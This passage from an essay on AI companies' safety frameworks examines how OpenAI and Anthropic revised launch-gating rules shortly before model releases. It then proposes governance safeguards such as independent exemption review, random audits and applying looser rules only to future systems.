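On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might be at that level. The next day, it published a list of stricter controls and said it was pausing only the internal work that did not yet meet them. On 18 August, the company told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It released Astra on 3 September without having announced a finished rewrite. On 28 September, OpenAI was still working on a framework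 for its new training practices.

Whether OpenAI obeyed its rule depends on what "specified" means. If a list of controls in a blog post counts, the required halt lasted less than a day. If the rule required a full Critical standard written into the framework, as the company had said it expected, OpenAI should have stopped all further development of Astra until it had one. The controls it added were stricter than before, and waiting for a new document would not by itself have made anyone safer. Even so, the company was deciding what the standard required when it already had a finished model almost ready to sell.

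### Honest revision and yielding look the same

People who write rules before the facts are known will get some of the rules wrong. Anthropic at first required comprehensive tests every three months, but found that this pushed its teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly, so in 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. A company that could never correct its rules in this way would soon start ignoring them.

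On 14 May 2025, eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Opus 4 was the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic explained that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a trick for getting past the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. That may well be right, but it doesn't explain the timing, because it would have been equally right on 31 March, when Anthropic revised the same policy without making this change.

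OpenAI published its revised framework on 15 April 2025, one day before it launched o3. The revision removed persuasion from the list of dangers that could block a launch. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and was better handled through its usage rules. The old rules allowed the release of models rated medium for persuasion, as GPT-4o had been, so the change probably wasn't what allowed o3 to launch.

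In each case, an outsider sees a model close to launch, a rule that might have delayed or blocked it, and a sensible explanation for changing the rule. The explanation is poor evidence of good faith, because a team that was giving in to pressure would write one too. Some of the people who approve the change may not know whether they are fixing a bad rule or giving in to pressure. Vaughan's account of NASA suggests that sincere engineers can move a limit several times and believe each move was sound.

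### Separating the two

The person who decides whether a system needs review should not work for the team that wants to launch it. OpenAI partly does this, since its safety panel has the final say when it is unclear whether a model is covered. But the panel can rule only on cases that somebody sends it. A safer default is to treat every release as covered until someone outside the team signs an exemption and gives a reason. The company should keep these exemptions with the panel's verdicts and put a random sample of the exempted systems through the full gate. If five unsafe systems had been exempted, checking one exemption in five would catch at least one 67% of the time.

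Doubtful cases should go through the gate. Suppose, as before, that a serious failure is 100 times as bad as a delay, and that the gate stops 80% of unsafe systems. A full review is then worth the delay whenever the chance that the system is unsafe exceeds 1.25%. A short review that causes a tenth of the delay and catches only half of the unsafe systems is worth doing above 0.2%. The company can therefore give small updates a short review, and it rarely needs to exempt anything outright.

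Reviewers should compare each update with the last version that went through the full gate. If they compare it only with the previous version, ten updates that each improve a dangerous skill by 5% will all look minor, although together they improve the skill by 63%.

The simplest way to stop a company from loosening a rule to get the current launch through is to apply the looser rule only to systems whose testing has not yet begun. If it applied to any later launch, a company that releases a model every few weeks could change the rule and delay the launch by two weeks. Anthropic's policy does not delay looser rules in this way. Its board must approve a change after consulting the Trust, but the company may publish the new version on the day it takes effect.

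Stricter rules can apply immediately. Many revisions tighten some rules and loosen others, so someone has to identify which changes do which. The panel can apply the old and new rules to the system awaiting a decision and to a few past cases, and treat any clause that changes a hold to a pass as a loosening.

Sometimes the existing rule will be wrong and the system it is blocking will be safe. The decision owner can then sign a recorded override and leave the rule unchanged until after the launch. If she was right, the company will have good evidence for changing the rule before the next launch.
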